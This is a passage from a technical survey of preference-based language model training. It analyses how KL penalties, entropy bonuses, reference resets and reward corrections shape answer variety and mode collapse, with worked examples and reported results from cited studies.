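$$\frac{db}{dt} = -0.3\, b(1-b) + m\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - b\right)$$

With the KL penalty instead, it follows

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -0.3\, b(1-b) + \tau\, b(1-b) \ln \frac{1-b}{b}$$

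Both second terms push B back up when it is rare. Mutation adds about $m/2$ per unit of time however rare B becomes, while the penalty adds an amount that shrinks almost in proportion to $b$. When $m$ and $\tau$ are both 0.03, mutation holds B at 4.8% and the penalty holds it at 0.005%. When both are 0.008, mutation holds B at 1.3% and the penalty holds it at nearly zero.

Mutation corresponds to a KL penalty with its two arguments swapped. Under the replicator equation, a penalty of $m\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$ produces exactly the mutation term. This penalty becomes infinite if the policy $\pi$ drops an answer that the reference $\mu$ gives. The usual penalty, $\tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$, stays finite in that case. If the reference gives A and B equally often, the penalty for dropping B altogether is only $0.69\tau$.

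### The same split under reward-based training

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what RLHF and DPO do with a divided population. If a share $p$ of people prefers answer $y$ to its only rival, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

This follows from the RLHF formula, because a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these people gives the two answers scores that differ by $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of $\beta$, so training raises the population's preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. For an 80 to 20 split with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the odds in favor of the majority's answer become $4^{10}$, about a million to one.

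The coefficients $\beta$ and $\tau$ are in different units, so leaving B with 4.7% at $\tau = 0.1$ doesn't show that the preference game is gentler than reward training at $\beta = 0.1$. $\beta$ is measured in units of reward, where the 80 to 20 preference is worth $\ln 4 = 1.39$. $\tau$ is measured in units of win rate, where the same preference is worth 0.3. The two methods give equal odds when $\tau$ is about $0.22\beta$, so $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to $\tau \approx 0.022$.

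There is also no fixed factor for converting a difference in reward into a gap in win rates. When people are split almost evenly, the gap is about a quarter of the difference. As they approach unanimity, the difference in reward grows without limit, but the gap in win rates can't exceed 0.5. So if RLHF and the game are set to treat an 80 to 20 split alike, RLHF suppresses answers that almost everyone rejects more sharply than the game does.

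Munos and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.05 for their RLHF baseline and 0.008 for their game-based models. If the starting model splits evenly between the two kinds of poem, the odds against free verse would be about $10^{12}$ to 1 under RLHF and $2 \times 10^{16}$ to 1 under game-based training. The game-based penalty is weaker here, though by less than the sixfold difference in coefficients suggests, and in practice a reader would not see a free-verse poem under either method.

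### Two jobs for one coefficient

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that a KL penalty combines two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \mu), \qquad H(\pi, \mu) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \ln \mu(y)$$

$H(\pi)$ is the Shannon entropy, so the first term rewards spreading probability across answers. The second term, the cross-entropy, penalizes answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. Since $\beta$ multiplies both terms, lowering it to let the model learn more from people's preferences also lowers the reward for variety.

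Their method, *Soft Preference Learning* (SPL), gives each term its own coefficient:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \mu)$$

With two answers, the solution is $\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the same solution as RLHF and DPO, which use an ordinary KL penalty. Setting $\alpha = 1$ stops training from exaggerating the preference, and a small $\beta$ then weakens the starting model's bias. Suppose the starting model writes free verse 1% of the time and free verse is preferred 20% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model writes free verse 13.6% of the time. With the ordinary KL penalty, it does so 0.25% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about once in 100 million answers at $\beta = 0.1$.

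Raising each answer's probability under the policy that DPO aims for to the power $\beta/\alpha$ gives the same policy, so $\alpha/\beta$ works as a temperature. Ordinary temperature sampling flattens the distribution over each token separately, and a few unlikely tokens are enough to derail a text. SPL instead flattens the distribution over whole answers, which keeps them in the same order from most to least likely.

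To test this, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with DPO and with SPL at $\beta = 0.1$. When asked 100 times for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same name and gender for the doctor and the same family relationship. Raising the token temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many non-words. SPL at $\alpha/\beta = 2$ added a similar amount of variety with much less damage to the text.

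They also drew 16 answers to each of 500 chat prompts and plotted three measures of variety against three of quality. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling in all nine pairings, but it beat every sampling method, including ones that cut off unlikely tokens, in only six. Quality still fell as $\alpha$ rose. The best results came from settings between DPO and the proportional policy at $\alpha = 1$.

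Their maths experiment shows that the variety has a downside. They sampled up to 128 solutions to each problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and counted a problem as solved if any sample was right.

| Problems | Samples | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, $\alpha/\beta = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
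| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

Variety helps on hard problems if the user can make many attempts and recognize a correct one, but it gives clearly worse results to someone who asks an easy question once. When Slocum and colleagues added a cut-off for unlikely tokens to both DPO and SPL, the results on hard problems were mixed, with DPO ahead on GSM8K and SPL ahead on a harder set.

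The viewpoint test used 32 answers to each of 60 political statements, and a language model rated how much each answer agreed with the statement. SPL at $\alpha/\beta = 2$ produced a wider spread of stances than DPO. This is evidence of more varied views, but the spread may not match that of any actual population.

A model that matches people's preferences exactly may also copy their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report that raters in their chat data disagreed 37% of the time, and that much of this is probably random error. If 20% of people chose free verse because they misread the question, a model that writes it 20% of the time is reproducing that mistake. Exaggerating the majority view somewhat would then help filter out errors, as a majority vote does. But a developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether people in the minority have different taste or made a mistake.

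### A bonus that ignores the starting model

Xiao and colleagues start from the target and work backwards. They want the policy to match people's preferences proportionally, $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$, and they ask which regularizer $R(\pi(y))$, added to the reward, makes that policy optimal. The first-order condition for the optimum leads to a differential equation:

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

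Its solutions are $R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$, and the two constants don't affect which policy is best. Averaged over answers, $-\ln \pi$ is the Shannon entropy. So the only regularizer of this form that matches preferences is an entropy bonus of weight 1, with no penalty for leaving the starting model. This *preference matching* regularizer is SPL with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and it gives free verse its 20% however often the starting model wrote it.

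The new regularizer failed on real text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. Their smaller model, OPT-1.3B, had a perplexity of 2,344 with the new regularizer and about 7 with ordinary RLHF. They attribute this to the number of possible answers. Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, the reward model has never learned to score them, and an entropy bonus spreads probability over them as readily as over good poems. The pull towards the reference policy causes the bias against free verse, but it also keeps the text readable.

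Their remedy is to apply the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They report that this brought the model's preferences between pairs of answers closer to the reward model's, by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B on a KL-based measure. The 29% comes from the reward scaling at which ordinary RLHF did worst, and the improvement at another scaling was 13%.

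Better matching didn't bring more entropy. In the two headline comparisons, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 and from 1.85 to 1.71. A small example shows how a partial entropy bonus can do this. Suppose the reference policy gives four options 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the threshold is 30%, and people like all four equally. The first two options no longer pay any charge for being unlikely, while the last two still do, so the optimum is about 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. The effective number of options falls from 3.2 to 2.7. (The reported entropies are so low that they are probably averages per token. The new method's answers were about twice as long, so the total entropy of an answer may have risen.)

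The same separation works in a preference game. With an entropy bonus $\alpha$ and a cross-entropy charge $\beta$, the equilibrium is

$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\alpha}$$

so $\alpha = 0.22$ and $\beta = 0.022$ give free verse 13.6% from a reference of 1%, the same as the SPL setting above. But the experiments by Slocum and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues all used reward-based training, so they are only indirect evidence about how this would work in self-play.

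### Resetting the reference policy

Some researchers want less protection than a fixed penalty gives. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object that the penalized equilibrium may not reflect people's true preferences. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, object that the penalized equilibrium no longer wins at least half its comparisons against every rival.

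In the poem game, always answering A beats a policy that gives B with probability $b$, with a win rate of $0.5 + 0.3b$. At $\tau = 0.1$, with a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, that win rate is 51.4%, which seems too small an advantage to worry about. A policy that keeps B at its proportional 20% loses by more, 56 to 44. If the reference policy gave the rhymed poem (A) only 1% of the time, the equilibrium at $\tau = 0.1$ would give it 17% of the time and lose to always-A by 75 to 25. The objection is strongest in this last case, where a poor starting model holds back the answer that most people want.

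Both methods solve the penalized game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{0.3/\tau}$, so after $k$ rounds from an even start the odds are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{0.3k/\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, free verse has a probability of 4.7% after one round, 0.25% after two and 0.012% after three. Running $k$ rounds at strength $\tau$ gives the same result as one round at strength $\tau/k$, so even at $\tau = 1$, free verse falls from 43% after one round to 4.7% after ten. The floor of $e^{-1/(2\tau)}$ still applies within each round, but as a fraction of the previous round's probability, so the minimum probability shrinks every round.

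Resetting makes more sense in a cycle. Each round amounts to a mirror descent step of size $1/\tau$ that uses the payoffs at the new policy instead of the old one:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_{k+1})/\tau}$$

The extragradient method approximates this by taking a trial step. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that for any $\tau$ the policy never moves further from the equilibrium and eventually converges to one, provided some Nash policy includes every answer the initial model can give. The poem game doesn't meet that condition, but the calculation above shows that its policy still converges to always-A. In the cycle, where the penalized equilibrium was 57%, 18% and 25%, resetting the reference leads back to the original 50%, 2% and 48%. This removes the risk of the policy spiralling outward, but it also removes most of the variety that a fixed reference added.

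It is hard to tell when a penalized game has reached its equilibrium, so Wang and colleagues replace the reference on a fixed schedule. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, for safety over three rounds of self-play, and found that resetting the reference clearly outperformed keeping it fixed. After one round, the trained model won 52% of comparisons with the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4o, and after three rounds it won 80%. Most of the other comparisons were losses or ties. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues report that their method won at least 60.2% of comparisons against every other algorithm they tested on Llama 3 8B, and at least 56.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. They acknowledge the concern that repeated resets could let the model drift until quality suffers, but report that training stayed stable. These results are good, but they measure answer quality, and a model that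 had stopped writing free verse altogether could achieve them too.

Resetting doesn't have to eliminate the minority answer. If the penalized game also has a separate entropy bonus with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$, each reset carries over only a fraction $\beta/\alpha$ of the previous log odds, and the odds settle at

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{0.3/(\alpha - \beta)}$$

With $\alpha - \beta$ near 0.22, free verse would end at 20% even if the original model almost never wrote it. But each reset would weaken the original model's influence, which helps keep the text readable, and the perplexity of 2,344 is a reason to expect unreadable output.

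## Equally good answers

A model asked to name a Spanish-speaking country can correctly answer Spain or Paraguay. Suppose people like both answers equally. A model that sometimes gives one and sometimes the other then wins as many comparisons as one that always says Spain.

Without a penalty, every policy in this game ties with every other, so every policy is a Nash policy. The mix of answers therefore depends on the starting model, the regularizer, the update rule and chance, not on the equilibrium condition.

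### A ratio that training inherits

Suppose the reference policy says Spain 99 times as often as Paraguay. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the equilibrium odds are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}\, e^{(P(A \succ \pi) - P(B \succ \pi))/\tau} = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)}$$

The two win rates are equal, so the exponent is zero and the ratio stays 99 to 1 at every penalty strength $\tau$. The ratio also stays the same when training removes wrong answers. If the reference policy outputs Brazil 50% of the time, Spain 49.5% and Paraguay 0.5%, training that eliminates Brazil doubles the other two probabilities, to 99% and 1%.

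A preference for the rare answer could offset the bias. At $\tau = 0.1$, people would have to prefer Paraguay 96 to 4 to make the two answers equally likely, but at $\tau = 0.008$ they would have to prefer it only 53.7 to 46.3. A weaker penalty therefore gives people's preferences more influence, but it doesn't reduce the bias when people like both answers equally.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove the same result for reward-based training and combine it with the exponential effect of reward differences. With a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, the better answer ends up about $10^{43}$ times as likely as one that was equally likely before training. They conclude that the objective itself causes collapse, since even perfect optimization would produce it.

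The mathematics is right, but GX-Chen and colleagues count two different things as "collapse" because they want every high-reward answer to have high probability. Exaggerating a small difference in reward removes variety that the model had, while inheriting a 99 to 1 ratio only fails to add variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a much weaker standard. It states that KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse because every answer keeps some probability, and a 99 to 1 split easily meets that standard.

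Swapping the arguments of the KL penalty, which made it act like mutation in the poem game, doesn't help either, because tied answers still end up in the same ratio as in the reference policy. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports better results on maths and database queries with a different divergence, which keeps the model's coverage of solutions broad by continually referring back to the initial policy. This is a good way to keep variety that the initial policy already has, but the Paraguay example requires a method that adds variety.

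### Raising the reward of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that pass it, the algorithm picks the one most likely under the reference policy as an anchor, $z$, and gives every other good answer the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\mu(z)}{\mu(y)}$$

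At $\beta = 0.1$, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, the correction raises Paraguay's reward to 1.46 and leaves Spain's at 1. The extra 0.46 exactly cancels the reference policy's bias toward Spain, so the best policy gives each answer half the time. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. The correction erases differences in quality among answers above the threshold, so if a developer sets the threshold too low, the policy will give some answers equally often even though people prefer one to another.

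In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either number in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then sampled ten answers to each of a set of creative prompts. GRPO and RLOO are standard methods that compare several sampled answers to the same prompt.

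| | Reward from a second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Distance in meaning | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, swapped KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

Quality improved, and so did variety of wording. The standard error on the last column is about 0.25, so only the 4.6 looks like a real gain. Distance in meaning fell under every method, and MARA didn't recover any of it.

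In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) similarly even out the probabilities of correct answers by subtracting $\gamma \ln \mu(y)$ from the reward for those answers only. At the optimum, the odds between two correct answers are their reference odds raised to the power $1 - \gamma/\beta$, so with $\gamma = \beta/2$ a 99 to 1 ratio becomes about 10 to 1. They found that applying the same bonus to all answers helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on a set of competition maths problems. Restricting it to correct answers improved results on both. This restriction is harder to apply to poems, because nobody can check which ones are correct.

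### When the update favours the common answer

When the task was to pick 1 or 2, the training runs ended with the model choosing only one number. In theory, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the model lost the other number while training toward the optimum.

Under the replicator equation, only a difference in payoffs changes the log odds, so tied answers keep their ratio throughout training. Ordinary *policy gradient* training follows a different rule. Suppose the model has an adjustable number $z_i$, called a logit, for each answer, and $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Moving the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest gives

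$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i a_i, \qquad \frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the *advantage* $a_i$ is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward. The factor $p_i$ appears because changing the logit of a rare answer barely affects the average. If two tied answers are both better than average, the commoner one therefore gains on the other.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows how to remove the factor. Its method measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes instead of how much the logits change, and this recovers the replicator equation. But it also makes the sampled updates noisier. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the sampled version has to divide by the probability of the sampled answer, so the update for a 1% answer is multiplied by 100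 on the rare occasions when that answer is sampled.

Preference-game methods differ in how they treat equally good answers. SPPO sets a target for each answer's log probability that depends only on its win rate, so tied answers get the same target. The language-model version of Nash-MD uses the preference model's output as a reward for gradient steps, so it is closer to the policy gradient rule.

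### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) start from the policy gradient rule in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* and argue that collapse is inevitable and exponential, even when answers have equal rewards. In their account, the more common answer gets a larger update, which makes it even more common, and nothing in the objective restores the balance.

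If every answer ties, though, every advantage is zero, so exact training doesn't change the model's probabilities. A model that answers "Spain" 60% of the time and "Paraguay" 40% of the time keeps that split.

Adding a wrong answer makes the policy move. Give A and B a reward of 1 and the wrong answer a reward of 0, and let $w$ be the wrong answer's share. The average reward is $1 - w$, so A and B both have an advantage of $w$, and

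$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_A}{p_B} = w\,(p_A - p_B)$$

The more common answer gains, but the advantage that drives the gain shrinks as the model makes fewer mistakes. Once A dominates, the rule gives $dw/dt \approx -2w^2$, so $w$ is about $1/(2t)$. The log ratio of A to B then grows at a rate of about $1/(2t)$, so the ratio itself grows as the square root of time. The table shows exact training starting from 40%, 20% and 40%.

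| Time | A | B | Wrong answer | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| 13 | 75.5% | 18.9% | 5.6% | 4 |
| 96 | 90.3% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.005% | 100 |

A lemma in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) makes this easy to solve. Under the policy gradient rule, $e^{-z_i}$ changes at a rate that depends on the answer's reward but not on its own probability, so if A and B have the same reward, the difference between $e^{-z_A}$ and $e^{-z_B}$ stays constant.

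The ratio therefore grows without limit, as Sinha and colleagues say, but each tenfold increase takes about a hundred times as long as the last. Early on, B's probability hardly declines, and A gains almost all of the probability that the wrong answer loses. The replicator equation would have split it two to one between A and B. In a preference game where A and B tie and always beat the wrong answer, the advantages are half as large, so the same path takes twice as long.

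Under the policy gradient, an inferior answer doesn't decline exponentially, even when payoffs are unequal. In the 60 to 40 game between the river and thief metaphors, the replicator equation takes 46 units of time to go from an even mix to 99 to 1, and 23 more to reach 999 to 1. The policy gradient takes 541 units to reach the first ratio and about 4,500 more to reach the second. The factor $p_i$ that Sinha and colleagues blame for collapse slows the decline of an inferior answer once it's rare.

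They also say that collapse doesn't depend on entropy or KL regularization. But a regularizer changes the objective, and exact training with a KL penalty moves toward an optimum where the probabilities of equally good answers are in the same ratio as in the reference model.

### Collapse by chance

In practice, training relies on sampled answers, and sampling can cause the collapse that exact training avoids. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies two sampled forms of policy gradient on a model with $K$ equally good answers and one bad one. REINFORCE draws one answer and makes it more likely if it earns a reward. GRPO draws a group, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and skips the update if all the rewards are the same. The paper's theorem states that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, one good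 answer eventually ends up with all the probability, with probability 1.

One step of the proof appears to be invalid. It bounds the average of $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the leading answer's gain in log odds, and then treats the result as a bound on the average of $e^{-u}$, which Jensen's inequality doesn't justify. Suppose only two answers remain, both good, and one of them, A, has probability $p$. A REINFORCE step of size $\eta$ raises the log odds of A by $2\eta(1-p)$ with probability $p$, and lowers them by $2\eta p$ otherwise. The average change is zero, so the log odds wander with no overall trend. Near either extreme they barely move, because the model almost always draws the common answer and learns little from it. A long run therefore spends nearly all its time with most of the probability on one answer. That answer can change in principle, but a developer who ships the last policy still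 gets a collapsed model.

Experiments support the practical conclusion. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a small artificial policy with three correct outputs. When the outputs started with equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever one the first samples happened to favour, until the policy collapsed onto it. When the probabilities started unequal, the policy collapsed onto the output that was most likely at the start. They calculate that the expected change GRPO makes to the log odds between two correct answers is proportional to the gap between their probabilities. To counter this, they penalised uneven probabilities among correct answers, which raised the share of AIME24 competition maths problems solved within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points.

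A KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back toward the initial policy. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers have the same proportions as in the initial policy. But the pull is weak when the penalty is small, and the penalty can't act on an answer that the model no longer samples. This probably explains the runs that settled on one number.

The penalty can only preserve the variety of the starting model, so another approach is to improve that model. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. The averaged model kept much of the early checkpoint's greater variety and the late one's greater accuracy. Training it further with GRPO reached higher accuracy with less data than training either checkpoint alone.

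### Dividing by popularity

Sinha and colleagues change the reward instead. They divide it by the current probability of the answer, a correction they call inverse probability scaling. In exact training the log odds then follow

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = (r_i - r_j) - (p_i - p_j)\,R$$

where $R$ is the sum of all the rewards. For tied answers the first bracket is zero and the second pulls them towards equality. They prove that the policy converges to $p_i = r_i/R$ from any start, so Spain and Paraguay would each reach 50%, even from 99 to 1.

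The experiments use fixed rewards, but if we use win rates as the rewards in a two-answer preference game, the rule makes the odds between the two answers settle at the square root of the preference odds. For example, an 80 to 20 preference for rhyme over free verse gives a 2 to 1 mix in favor of rhyme. An answer that nobody prefers disappears.

To test the method, the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, all of them listed. The table shows the share of valid solutions that the trained models found.

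| | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are big improvements, though the first depends on the settings. The method found 17.6% of the causal graphs with groups of 4 samples, and between 26% and 35% with groups of 32.

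The method estimates an answer's probability by counting how often it appears in the group. That works when answers repeat exactly, as country names do. But a group of 16 poems will usually contain 16 different texts. Each has an estimated probability of one sixteenth, so all the rewards go up by the same factor and the correction does nothing. To apply the method to poems, a developer must first decide which texts count as the same answer.

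### Which variety does a regularizer count?

The same problem affects an entropy bonus, because it counts texts, and one idea may have many phrasings. With entropy weight $\alpha$ and reference weight $\beta$, as in the objective of Slocum and colleagues, each text's reference probability enters the optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. Suppose an idea has total reference probability $m$, spread evenly over $n$ phrasings that people like equally. Adding up the phrasings gives the idea a weight of

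$$n \left( \frac{m}{n} \right)^{\beta/\alpha} = m^{\beta/\alpha}\, n^{1 - \beta/\alpha}$$

times the usual factor for its payoff. An ordinary KL penalty has $\alpha = \beta$, so $n$ drops out, and splitting an answer into equivalent phrasings changes nothing. At $\alpha/\beta = 2$, an idea with 100 phrasings gets 10 times the weight it would get with one. With a pure entropy bonus it gets 100 times the weight.

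Suppose a model is asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The reference policy argues for and against a ban equally often, and people like both answers equally, but the model has 100 ways to phrase the case for a ban and only one way to phrase the case against.

| | KL penalty only | $\alpha/\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers for the ban | 50% | 91% |
| Entropy over texts | 3.0 | 4.5 |
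| Effective number of texts | 20 | 89 |
| Effective number of viewpoints | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Entropy rises by half, but the model now argues for the ban ten times as often as against it. A developer who tracked only entropy would see a clear gain in variety and miss this imbalance.

This is a constructed case, and the effect may be small if both views have about as many phrasings. Slocum and colleagues found a wider spread of political stances at this same setting than with DPO, so exaggerating preferences less apparently outweighed any such distortion in their test. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes a more extreme mismatch in image generators, where the noise schedule keeps the policy's entropy constant throughout training while the pictures become visibly more alike.

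This problem fully affects MARA, because its target gives every good text the same probability. In the car-ban example, it would argue for the ban 99% of the time. This may be why, in the creative experiment, it increased the variety of word sequences but not the distance in meaning between answers.

A grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows how training can favour a result that has more routes to it. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and 7 to the second. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training, but later went to the first almost every time. A bonus for the entropy of whole paths would favour the first destination by only 5 to 1 at the optimum, so the update rule or sampling must have caused the rest of the imbalance. Inverse probability scaling, with frequencies counted by destination, kept the policy reaching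 both.

### Near-copies in the preference data

Voting theorists call a rule *independent of clones* if adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. The unpenalized Nash policy has this property for exact copies, but standard reward models don't. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding near-copies, such as answers that differ by one synonym, can substantially change the rewards that standard fitting produces.

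The colour example from voting theory shows why. A majority ranks blue first, but red has the highest average win rate, at 63% against 57% for blue, counting a colour's comparison with itself as half a win. If the data contain four near-identical reds, each red's average falls to 57% and blue's rises to 58%, because a majority prefers blue to each red. The reward model now ranks blue first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

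Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving an answer less weight when fitting the rewards the more it resembles others in the data, so that a cluster of near-copies counts roughly as one answer. They prove that the resulting rewards remain stable when near-copies are added. In a case study with language models as annotators and many answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones.

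The correction applies to the reward model, not the policy, so a policy trained on the corrected rewards with an entropy bonus would still favour whichever side of the car-ban debate can be phrased in more ways. Measuring entropy over groups of similar texts could prevent that, but only if the groups separate viewpoints. Grouping texts by shared words may not do this, because two essays on the car ban can use mostly the same words and reach opposite conclusions.

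## Language models trained by self-play

The small games assume exact updates and a short list of answers. Neither assumption holds in real training, so only measurement can show whether that training narrows what a model writes. The best-known experiments mostly measured whether answers got better, and there is little evidence about variety.

### Choosing an opponent

In 2023 Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned a T5 language model on example summaries. The rewards came from a preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. They trained every version for 10,000 steps with a KL penalty of $\tau = 0.008$, each against a different geometric mixture of its current policy and the starting policy. They then used a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up.

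| Weight on the starting policy in the opponent | Wins against pure self-play | Wins against RLHF | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 50.0% | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (starting policy only) | 21.1% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

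A light mixture of 0.125 did best, beating every other model in the experiment. The results don't change smoothly, though. The drop from 59.2% to 50.4% is larger than the sampling error of about 2 points, so some of the differences probably come from chance variation between training runs. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration, not as proof that one method is better.

The last row gives some indication of how far these runs were from their targets. That version trained only against the starting model, so its objective was its win rate against that model minus the KL penalty. It scored 93.3% on that objective, by the preference model used in training and with the penalty included. The version at 0.125 scored 98.6%, although it trained against a different opponent. If the last version had reached its optimum, no other policy could have scored higher on its objective.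 Overfitting to the preference model, which Munos and colleagues suspect, can't explain a lower score from that same preference model. More likely, 10,000 steps weren't enough, perhaps because nearly every decent summary beats a weak fixed opponent and the comparisons stop being informative.

If training fell short of equilibrium in this simple case, the self-play runs may well have too, so their policies were probably far less extreme than the equilibrium calculated for the poem game. The experiments measured only preferences, so the variety of the summaries is unknown.

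### Adding a penalty to SPPO

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test of regularization. Their method, RSPO, adds a penalty to SPPO's loss function for moving away from the reference policy and changes nothing else. The main experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and ran for three rounds, each on a different third of about 60,000 prompts. As in the original SPPO experiments, PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, compared five sampled answers to each prompt.

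They measured quality on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The reported win rate is corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. To measure variety, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt, kept the first 200 tokens of each, and computed self-BLEU, where a lower score means more varied wording.

| Penalty | Win rate after round 3 | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
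|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| Ordinary and swapped KL | 35.4% | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.714 |
| Ordinary KL | 34.2% | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.691 |

The ordinary KL penalty increased variety the most, lowering self-BLEU by 0.067 compared with SPPO. Combining both KL penalties gave the best win rate and about two thirds of that gain in variety. The chi-squared penalty, which rises steeply as an answer becomes much more common than it was in the reference policy, slightly improved both win rate and variety. So in this experiment, regularization could improve quality and variety together.

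The win rate was sensitive to tuning. Reducing the coefficient on the swapped KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the best result from 35.4% to 32.2%. The gains were smaller on other models. The ordinary KL penalty raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% on LLaMA-3-8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% on Gemma-2-2B. The diversity table covers only Mistral.

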